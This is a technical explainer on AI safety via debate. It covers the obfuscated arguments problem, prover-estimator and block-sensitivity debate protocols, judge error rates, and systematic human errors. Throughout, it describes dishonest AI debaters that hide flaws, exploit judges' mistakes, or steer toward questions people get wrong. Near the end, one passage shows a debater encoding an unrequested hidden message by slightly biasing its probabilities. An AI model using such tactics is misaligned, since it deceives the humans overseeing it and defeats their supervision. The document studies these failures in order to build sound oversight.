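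After proving the theorem, Irving and colleagues wrote that "we do not expect tractable machine learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE". They drew the more modest conclusion that, in principle, debate need be limited only by the capacity of the models and our ability to train them, not by supervision. Weaker debaters settle fewer questions, and they can also get easy questions wrong.

### Flaws that nobody can find

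In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments with human debaters and judges. They had changed the rules to fix several problems, but one remained. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew contained a flaw but neither could locate it. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Bob can tell that she is wrong without knowing a factor. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem, but it leaves 64. Alice then argues that a number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is a little over 9 for 91. She claims that 91 has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9, so it is prime. Bob knows that one of these two claims is false, but he has to say which one in order to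 win.

Bob can find the factor 7 of 91 by trying a few divisions. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, is much harder. A computer can show almost at once that it isn't prime, but nobody has published a factor. If Bob could always tell which half of the remaining range contained a factor, he would find one after about 1,000 such choices.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob picks a part at random, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one. If the debate goes three levels deep, with 100 parts at each level, his chance of reaching the flaw is one in a million. Otherwise he ends up disputing something true, and the judge rules for Alice.

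The proof for bisection used two steps: if Alice's claim is false, at least one half of it is false, and Bob then disputes a false half. The first step still holds, but the second fails because it assumes that Bob can work out which half is false. He still has a winning strategy in the theorem's sense, which means only that the strategy exists, whether or not anyone knows it.

The question was easy enough for the judge to answer alone by running the primality test, so all the difficulty came from how Alice chose to argue.

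Banning such arguments doesn't solve the problem, because honest ones can look the same. A dishonest Bob can say he is sure that a correct proof contains a mistake but can't find it. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be right in the honest argument and almost certainly in the dishonest one too. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the example about primes to be a serious problem, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a primality test. They saw no similar way to tell the arguments apart in their debates about physics questions. Two honest arguments that they published had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

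A dishonest debater can pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the process. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer easily.

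Irving and others had warned years earlier that optimal play might be intractable. The new finding was how readily people produced such arguments in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hope had been "overly optimistic", and that we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. For polynomial-time debaters, this means the class MA, a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins and occasionally err.

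### Writing the argument out in full

Alice could hide the flaw because she chose how to split the claim. If the rules had made her defend a run of the primality test, Bob could have run the test himself. At each midpoint he would compare her configuration with his own, then dispute the first half if they differed and the second half if they agreed. Unlimited computing power would not help a liar here, because a deterministic machine has only one correct configuration at each step.

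*Doubly-efficient debate*, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, builds on this. They model human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. A task is a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgment. One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and the oracle decides whether a flaw is clear. The debaters predict what a person would say, so people have to answer only the questions that the judge asks.

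If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs time of order T log T, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge asks the human a constant number of questions. It reads about log T configurations in the bisection version and only the disputed step in the cross-examination version.

Alice may also have to produce something herself, such as the plan for the caffeine review. She supplies it as a witness, and the debate is about whether it passes the check. The protocol therefore covers problems solvable in polynomial time with access to human judgment. It also covers the corresponding version of NP if Alice can find the witness, but the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding it.

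Theorem 1 had no such limit on the length of the computation. For a machine that runs for 2^100 steps, the honest debater would again need more than 2^100 steps. Even a polynomial T can be too large in practice, because it counts steps that a person could check. The follow-up post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts. If the model solves a problem in 10,000 steps, and each step would take another 10,000 to justify to a person, the full argument has 100 million steps.

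In a two-stage debate, Alice writes down her 10,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she justifies only that one. This shortens the debate, but Bob may still have to search all 100 million steps, because Alice can fill the first stage with answers that neither debater is able to check, one of which is wrong.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of subproblem she relies on, using examples he has constructed so that he knows the solution. With primes, he could multiply two that he has chosen and ask her which interval contains a factor. If she can't answer, her confidence about the original intervals should carry little weight. The post says this approach works in some cases and fails in others.

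### Putting probabilities on the parts

A different reply is to stop asking Bob where the flaw is. In *prover-estimator debate*, the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, he only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
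3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the current claim. If this differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim. After the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

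Bob now wins when neither debater can find the flaw in a false claim. In the earlier example, where one part in 100 is false, he says that the claim is false and that exactly one part is false, with a 1% chance for each part. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She can't find the false part either, so she will almost certainly pick a true one, and Bob's 99% estimate that it is true is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he will be off by about a hundredth of a point.

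But Bob could give the same estimates when all 100 parts are true. Each estimate would be only slightly wrong, yet together they would imply that a true claim is false. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that still holds when the estimates are slightly wrong. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion requires all 100 parts to be true, ρ is 100.

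If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she can get a positive expected score against any Bob. If she is dishonest, some Bob can keep her average score low using not much more computation than she does, whether or not her argument is stable. Where no stable argument exists, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting a correct claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker might handle mathematical proofs instead, since one wrong step can ruin them.

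The guarantee for Bob holds on average over a distribution of questions, so he may lose on some of them. He may also need a different strategy for each of Alice's strategies. The amount of computation he needs relative to hers contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theorem is useful only when each claim has few parts. (The simple estimates for 100 parts above don't need the general construction.) The first version of the theorem, from 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected.

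The protocol covers problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a polynomial-time verifier with access to human judgment can check, provided Alice can find a stable argument.

### Checking a part at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob then shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A human judges the last subclaim. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

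In the earlier example about published papers, Alice marks two thirds of them as supporting an assumption. If her claim of a majority is false, at least a quarter of those marks are wrong, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of catching the lie by checking one marked paper at random. If they repeat the debate 20 times, the chance that he misses the lie every time is at most about 0.3%.

If Alice had instead marked 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. He may reject this kind of argument as too sensitive.

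For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to a weight he computes. A set of subclaims is *sensitive* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob chooses nonnegative weights with the smallest possible sum such that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1. That sum is the *fractional block sensitivity*.

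If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would correct it, so the set of those answers is sensitive and has weight at least 1. If the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with two thirds, ρ is 4. For a claim that needs all of its n parts, ρ is n. The same ρ measures stability in prover-estimator debate.

Over d levels, the chance of following the lie all the way down is at least 1/ρ^d, so on the order of ρ^d log n debates are enough to catch it almost every time. For the five-level tree of 9.5 billion leaves mentioned earlier, 4,700 debates are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability if ρ = 4. An honest Alice who can find a suitable way to split each claim and can answer the subclaims wins every debate. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob can use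 the same method against any opponent.

Bisection shows why this doesn't recover the PSPACE theorem. In bisection, each claim depends on both of its halves, so ρ = 2, and a run of 2^100 steps takes 100 rounds. If Bob chooses halves at random, he would catch a lie in about one of every 2^100 debates. The method is practical only when the tree is shallow enough to keep ρ^d manageable.

Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better while treating human judgment as a black box. Suppose all of Alice's answers are right, and Bob and the judge together ask m questions at the leaves, including any that Bob answers by predicting the human. With ρ = 4 and five levels, there is always a set of leaves where different human answers would overturn her conclusion, and the chance that at least one of the m questions lands in that set is at most m/1,024. With few questions, Bob and the judge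 would therefore usually miss such a difference. To be right 99% of the time whether or not the answers in that set differ, they need at least 1,004 questions. The proof assumes that every split has sensitivity at least 4 and that the questions at the leaves are all different.

Getting around this bound may require using the internal details of the judge's procedure instead of treating it as a black box. Some classical proof systems do this by using the procedure's code, but no one has such code for a human judge.

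| Protocol | What honest play requires | Problems covered, with human judgment on call |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | no limit on computing power | PSPACE |
| doubly-efficient debate | working through every step of an argument that a person could check | P, and NP if Alice can find the witness |
| prover-estimator debate | a stable argument from Alice; good probability estimates from Bob | problems with checkable proofs of both "yes" and "no", if stable |
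| block-sensitivity protocol | a stable argument from Alice; about ρ^d log n debates | the same problems, with a guarantee for each question |

If the human judge is a polynomial-time procedure, the problems in the last three rows are all in NP. So far, protocols that protect honest debaters with limited computing power have not covered the problems in PSPACE that lie outside NP.

### Can the debaters learn to win?

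A good strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. In prover-estimator debate, the proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates, and each correction requires the true answers. The finished strategy is reasonably small, but nobody could carry out the construction.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debate as a learning problem. Questions arrive one at a time. Alice proposes an answer, the two debaters argue about it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be using, but not which one. Nobody tells them the correct answers. The paper measures performance by how many of Alice's proposals are wrong.

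The debaters' goals matter a great deal. Suppose each debater tries to minimize its worst-case losses. Against a perfect Alice, Bob loses every round whatever he does, so by this standard all his strategies are equally good, including never objecting. In one example where he never objects, Alice has a 1/4 chance of starting with a wrong answer and a bad argument, and she then repeats them forever because she never loses. If Bob's score instead counts only the losses he could have avoided, he objects whenever it might help, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

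Even with this better objective, opposed debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed. In another example, the questions are the whole numbers and one special question. The debaters know that the answer for every number is no. They don't know the answer to the special question, but the judge reveals it whatever they argue, so cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. When the debaters are opposed, Alice has to guess, for each new number, which of two arguments will convince the judge, and Bob can defeat the wrong one. In the worst case she loses half the debates, however well she plays. She can toss a coin every time the special question comes up without making this worst case any worse. If that question comes up in every round, she then gets half her answers wrong.

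This result is weaker than it may sound, because an opposed Alice could remember the special answer once she has heard it, but her worst-case score gives her no reason to. The example is a good argument against judging debaters by that score alone, but a weaker one against having them oppose each other.

The result about unreliable judges applies even to debaters who cooperate. Suppose they face one question repeatedly and have 40 possible arguments, exactly one of which makes the judge say yes if the answer is yes, and none of which does if the answer is no. They can try two arguments per round and learn the answer in 20 rounds. If they alternate between proposing yes and no until then, they make 10 mistakes.

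If the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first five times, the debaters may have to try each argument six times, and Lechner and colleagues prove that any learner can then be made to average about 50 mistakes. In general, if d is the number of mistakes with a reliable judge, k misjudged rounds can cause on the order of dk mistakes. A randomized strategy can keep the average below 16dk. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k wrong labels cause only about k extra mistakes over a long run. Debaters are more vulnerable to errors because they see only the judge's verdicts.

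Lechner and colleagues also doubt that raw computing power is the right way to think about an AI system's advantage over a person. Most computer scientists expect that a quantum Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If so, an AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

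That fits what Barnes and Christiano saw with human experts. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer from long experience, yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Giving the debate more computing time wouldn't necessarily produce such an argument.

### Is supervision still the bottleneck?

A defender of the 2018 theorem can say that it was only meant to show that supervision need not be the limiting factor. This is still correct if the debaters play optimally. No later result contradicts the proof, and it rules out one reason for pessimism, the worry that a judge with limited time could never supervise anything much harder than what it can check alone.

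The defence works less well for debaters we could actually build, because it treats the debaters' strength and the quality of supervision as separate. Obfuscated arguments connect them. When Bob can't find the flaw, the judge rewards Alice for a lie, and training on that verdict makes her more likely to lie again. The lower bound of Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If human judgment is a black box, the number of judgments needed can grow as ρ^d, and extra computing power doesn't help unless it lets someone see how that judgment works.

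Irving and colleagues hoped that, in practice, lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Doubly-efficient debate makes refutation feasible when the honest side can work through the whole argument. When the argument is too long for that, the known guarantees apply only if the conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes in the argument.

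## What happens when the judge makes mistakes or the computation is random?

The proofs so far assume that the judge always applies its procedure correctly and that every step of the computation has one correct result. But human judges make mistakes, and many questions people care about involve chance.

### One wrong ruling

A single mistake can reverse the answer. Take the formula from earlier,

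∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z),

which is true. Suppose the judge evaluates seven of the eight leaves correctly but wrongly rules for Bob at (x, y, z) = (1, 0, 1). Alice can't open with x = 0, because Bob replies y = 1 and wins. If she opens with x = 1, he now replies y = 0. She loses with z = 0, as before, and the judge's mistake means that she also loses with z = 1. Bob has a winning strategy even though the formula is true.

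A mistake at (1, 1, 0) would have the same effect, but a mistake at any of the other six leaves would change nothing. The judge's accuracy is 7/8 in every case.

Two calculations with made-up numbers illustrate how much this matters in larger trees. In both, the debate has 20 one-bit moves, with Alice moving first and Bob last, so the tree has 2^20 (about a million) leaves.

In the first tree, Alice has a winning strategy that can lead to 1,024 leaves, and these are the only leaves that favour her. Suppose the judge gets each of these wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,024 rulings are right is 0.99^1,024, or about 0.00003. On average there are about ten mistakes, and Bob can win by steering the debate to any one of them. For Alice to have even a 50% chance of winning, the judge's error rate would have to be below 0.07%. In a tree of this kind with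 100 moves, it would have to be below one in a million billion.

Bisection debates are fragile in the same way. If Alice truthfully claims that a machine answers yes after 2^100 steps, Bob can steer the debate to any step, so he can beat her if the judge would wrongly reject even one. This matters a lot if the steps call for human judgment, but hardly at all when the judge only has to compare two configurations, which a computer can do reliably.

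In the second tree, all million leaves favour Alice, and the judge again makes independent mistakes. Let b be the probability that the judge wrongly rules for Bob at a leaf. Bob makes the last move and needs only one of two leaves to go his way, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − b)². Alice moves just before him, so he needs this to happen on both of the branches she can choose, and the probability becomes (1 − (1 − b)²)². Repeating the calculation for each pair of moves gives Bob's chance of having a winning strategy:

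| Judge's error rate | 2 moves | 6 moves | 10 moves | 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 30% | 26% | 14% | 1.5% | almost 0 |
| 40% | 41% | 45% | 54% | 99.7% |

Larsson and Babichenko (2019), in *Golden games*, prove that the dividing line in deep trees is an error rate of 1 minus the golden ratio of 0.618, or about 38%. Below it, Bob's chance of winning shrinks towards zero as the tree gets deeper, and above it, his chance approaches certainty. (If Alice had the last move, she could tolerate error rates of up to about 62%.) Exactly on the line, changing one well-chosen leaf would make the loser the winner in about 77% of very deep trees, and changing three would be enough in 99.9% of them.

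The judge's mistakes must be independent for this to hold. Bob also needs only 1,024 leaves for a winning strategy. Even if every leaf should go to Alice, Bob wins if the judge's mistakes cover all the leaves of one such strategy, which takes errors on only 0.1% of all leaves.

### Why accuracy on random debates is a poor guide

The result of a debate depends on how the judge rules on the transcripts the debaters choose, so a judge's accuracy on random transcripts can be misleading. In the first tree, only one leaf in 1,024 favours Alice, so a judge that always rules for Bob would be right on 99.9% of random transcripts but get the question wrong every time.

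The experiment with handwritten digits had a mild version of this problem, because successful lies clustered on 8 and 9 while the judge's mistakes on random pixels were more scattered. Kovařík and Carey therefore measure a debate design by how far the winning answer is from the truth when both debaters play optimally. They distinguish a guarantee that holds in every state of the world from one that holds only on average.

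A judge can also take advantage of debaters' freedom to choose what to show. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether raising the minimum wage tends to go with higher or lower productivity. Two economists take opposite sides, and the politician has time to check four historical cases from each. One economist has 32 supporting cases to choose from and the other has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing merely from seeing that they did.

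But the politician can announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases in advance and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The first economist can form 35,960 sets and the second only 70, so the first can submit the higher-ranked set about 99.8% of the time, even though the ranking has nothing to do with wages. This works because the economist on the right side has more true evidence to choose from, which may not be true in other disputes. Even with a complete description of the possible evidence, deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete.

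### Are people good enough judges?

Irving and colleagues hoped that above some threshold of judge quality, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They based this on the PSPACE theorem, but the theorem assumes a perfect judge and doesn't establish how much error is tolerable. The two trees suggest that the tolerable error depends on the question being debated. Some debates need a nearly perfect judge, while others need one that is right only about two thirds of the time, provided that its mistakes are independent.

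"AI Safety via Debate" gives *belief bias* as its main worry about human judges. This is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs instead of by its logic. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and if the debate follows only one line of argument, Bob may not have room to establish them all.

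Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies: taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, training judges or changing their instructions, and identifying questions people can't judge reliably. Some have support from psychology. For example, measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who is prone to belief bias, although findings are mixed on whether time pressure makes it worse. The debaters would probably also learn to influence the judge's bias. This would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

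Voting is very effective against independent errors. In the first tree, if each judge has an error rate of 1%, the chance that all 1,024 rulings are right is 0.003% with one judge, 74% with a majority vote of three, and 99% with five. But if all five judges share the same false belief, they make the same mistake, and voting doesn't correct it.

Recent work suggests that such systematic errors are a real obstacle. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses earlier experiments in which people seemed to check the work of AI systems successfully. It concludes that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the systems didn't, an advantage that shrinks as the systems improve.

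Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that carry out safety research, much of which has no clear criteria for success. They argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that optimization concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In the debate tree, training pushes play towards the leaves that the judge gets wrong, even if no debater tries to deceive the judge.

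Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate can handle correlated evidence. Suppose ten studies support a claim but all use the same flawed survey. A judge could assess each study's reasoning correctly and still be far too confident, because the ten studies together provide little more evidence than one would.

### Letting Bob overrule some of the answers

In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if human judgment is wrong on some limited set of questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) proposes a way to handle such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

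Alice argues that a claim is true. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. The protocol thus errs on the side of rejecting true claims.

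This is so cautious that Alice can lose even when every answer supports her. In the tree where all million leaves favour Alice, suppose a person answers a different question at each leaf. Bob needs to replace only 1,024 answers to win, which is less than 0.1% of them. If ε is 1% and all the questions count equally, he can replace that many.

A commenter on the proposal made a similar objection. Imagine replacing the human with an infallible source that knows whether any given program eventually halts, and let the debate be about one particular program. Bob can mark every question that bears on that program, because these are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her claim without the source. (The commenter assumed that Bob chooses his rule after hearing the question.)

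Much depends on how we weight the questions when we measure ε. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions people normally face from those that come up at the end of debates between trained debaters. People may well be right about nearly all everyday questions, but the debaters could steer towards strange ones that people get wrong. If we weight questions by how often debates reach them, Bob can no longer overrule the important ones with such a small ε. But then it is harder to believe that people are wrong on only a small fraction, since the debaters have an incentive to find the questions people get wrong.

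Another commenter asked how anyone could determine ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. One suggestion was to estimate ε using the more accurate answers that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes produce. The other was to raise ε until debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly. The person who suggested this conceded that it "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe.

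Bob's rule would also be far too long to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking him about each question as it arises. Cliff returns to the same frozen state after every question, so earlier questions can't influence his answers. The judge can test him on randomly chosen questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance.

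### Why bisection fails for a noisy simulation

Bisection fails when the steps of a simulation are random. Suppose a particle starts at position 0 and moves one unit left or right at each step, depending on a coin toss. After 1,000 steps, it is almost always within 100 units of 0. Alice claims that it ends at position 1,000.

Alice names 500 as the midpoint. Bob can dispute either half, but 500 moves to the right in a row are possible, so he can't prove that either is false. They continue until the judge has to decide whether the particle can go from 637 to 638 in one step. It can, so Alice wins, although the outcome she described has a probability of 1 in 2^1,000.

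The judge has treated the coin tosses as choices that Alice may make, so the debate determines only which outcomes are possible. We wanted to know which outcomes are likely, and in a noisy simulation almost any outcome may be possible.

In this example, Bob could object that the particle should have gone left about half the time. Irving and colleagues expect such objections to work in some cases, but they don't believe there is always a statistic that exposes a misleading run. Bob could also present an equally plausible run that ends somewhere else, to argue that one run can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same when Alice's run is typical.

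The theorem holds again if the question includes a *random seed*, a string from which the machine computes all its "random" numbers. Once the seed is fixed, the particle has exactly one correct position at every step, so the proof for bisection applies.

However, honest play becomes much harder. Alice may know well how such particles behave on average, but she now has to give the exact position after 500 steps for this particular seed. If there is no shortcut, she must run the whole simulation. Approximate knowledge is even less useful in a chaotic system, because small errors grow quickly. An error of one part in a billion that doubles at every step is as large as the measured quantity after 30 steps. Irving and colleagues think practical AI systems probably couldn't learn to play this version, and they left finding a natural debate for random simulations as an open problem.

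### Debating probabilities instead of outcomes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved part of this problem by having Alice state the probability of each result while a random draw decides which result occurs. As in their other protocols, some steps of the task call for human judgment, but different people may now answer the same question differently, so each possible answer has a probability. Alice claims that the whole task leads to "yes" with probability at least 2/3. The task must be one where this probability is either above 2/3 or below 1/3. Then, for each step:

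1. Alice states the probability that the result of this step is 1, given the results so far.
2. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the remainder is at most Alice's stated probability, the result is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
3. Bob may stop the debate and challenge Alice's stated probability.

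If Bob challenges a step, the judge repeats it many times and compares the average result with Alice's number. Alice wins if the two are close, and Bob wins otherwise. If Bob never challenges a step, the result of the last step decides the debate.

In the review of caffeine research, one step asks whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice says that a person would answer yes with probability 75%. If the copies supply 0.62 and 0.85, the sum is 1.47, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.47. This is below 0.75, so the debate continues as if the study has a flaw. If Bob challenges the 75%, the judge asks many people the question, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them say yes.

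Alice can no longer pick the noise, because as long as one of the two copies chooses its number at random, the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other copy does. In the particle example, she would have to say 50% at each step and accept the results of the random draws. If she says 99% to keep the particle moving right, Bob challenges her and wins.

### When small errors add up

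The judge can't measure a probability exactly, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors in Alice's numbers, but these errors can add up. Suppose a task asks 100 people and answers "yes" only if they all agree. If each person agrees with probability 99.7%, the answer is "yes" 74% of the time. Lowering that probability by one percentage point, to 98.7%, reduces this to 27%, which makes "no" the more likely answer.

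Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the task to be stable. A task is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probability of each human answer by at most δ always changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kδ. For the task with 100 people, K is at least 47. If the task instead picked one of the 100 people at random and adopted that person's answer, K would be about 1.

For a K-Lipschitz task of T steps, the honest debater needs time on the order of K²T log T, and the judge needs on the order of K² human judgments, however long the task is. Because the task is random, even a perfect debate can reach the wrong verdict by chance. The theorem guarantees the honest debater at least a 60% chance of winning. Taking the majority verdict of 101 separate debates reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to about 2%.

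The number of human judgments can be enormous even if it does not depend on T. With the constants in the published protocol, a challenge takes about 20 million judgments for K = 1 and about 44 billion for K = 47. A more careful analysis might reduce these figures considerably, but the bound would still grow with the square of K. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the method saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of T.

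The protocol also handles disagreement between people better than shared mistakes. If three quarters of people would call a sound study flawed, 75% is the right number for Alice to report, and asking more people will only confirm that number.

The tolerance for small errors also lets Alice slip in information about another matter by shifting all her probabilities slightly in one direction, as Holland and colleagues found. In their example, Alice correctly argues in a debate that a bridge is unsafe, but she also slants the evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked her to establish.

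As a remedy, Bob can challenge the average error over a series of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel over a long series, but a constant bias doesn't, so a series of 100 steps can reveal a bias about a tenth as large as a single step can. The judge has to check all those steps, which takes more human time. The remedy also targets only a steady bias. If Alice shifts some probabilities up and others down, the errors can cancel in the average and still encode a message.

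### Games against nature

Coin tosses can also replace Bob's choices entirely. In 1985, Christos Papadimitriou studied *games against nature*, in which Alice chooses her moves as usual but her opponent's moves are random. The answer is "yes" if she can win with probability at least 1/2. Papadimitriou proved that the problems these games can decide are exactly those in PSPACE (Feigenbaum, 1998, *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*).

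A random opponent can change the answer to a particular question. For example, the formula ∃x ∃z ∀y with the same three clauses as before is false, because Bob can always win by setting y equal to z. If y is chosen by a coin toss instead, it equals z only half the time. Alice can then win with probability 1/2, and the answer under Papadimitriou's rule becomes "yes".

We can correct for this by adding a coin toss at the start that makes Alice lose immediately if it comes up tails. If the original formula is true, she wins whenever this coin comes up heads, so her chance is exactly 1/2. If the formula is false and Bob has k variables, every strategy she could use loses to at least one of the 2^k possible sequences of replies. Her chance is then below 1/2, and the answer is "no". This turns every quantified formula into a game against nature with the same answer, so every problem in PSPACE can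 be reduced to one of these games.

Debates with random moves can't settle any problems outside PSPACE. A machine can search the tree branch by branch, as it does for an ordinary debate, but take the average of the two values wherever a coin decides the move. The averages are fractions with polynomially many digits, so they fit in polynomial memory. The same search works if Alice, Bob and chance all have moves. *Class Description*, part of an online catalogue of complexity classes, credits Papadimitriou with observing that this mixture also gives exactly PSPACE.

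Many planning problems under uncertainty are games against nature. One of Papadimitriou's examples is crossing a network in which links may fail as you travel. Deciding whether some strategy reaches the destination with probability at least 1/2 is PSPACE-complete. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* that even estimating the best possible chance of winning solitaire Mah-Jongg to within a certain factor is PSPACE-hard when the number of tiles is unlimited.

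A random Bob is much less useful for supervision than these results may suggest. If a formula has 50 variables for Bob and only one sequence of replies defeats Alice, coin tosses find it once in 2^50 debates on average. Shamir's theorem provides debates in which random replies expose a false claim with high probability, but it requires an explicit mathematical description of the judge's procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem fails in general once the computation can consult a black box, such as human judgment. Their protocols still work in that case because a second debater looks for Alice's mistakes.
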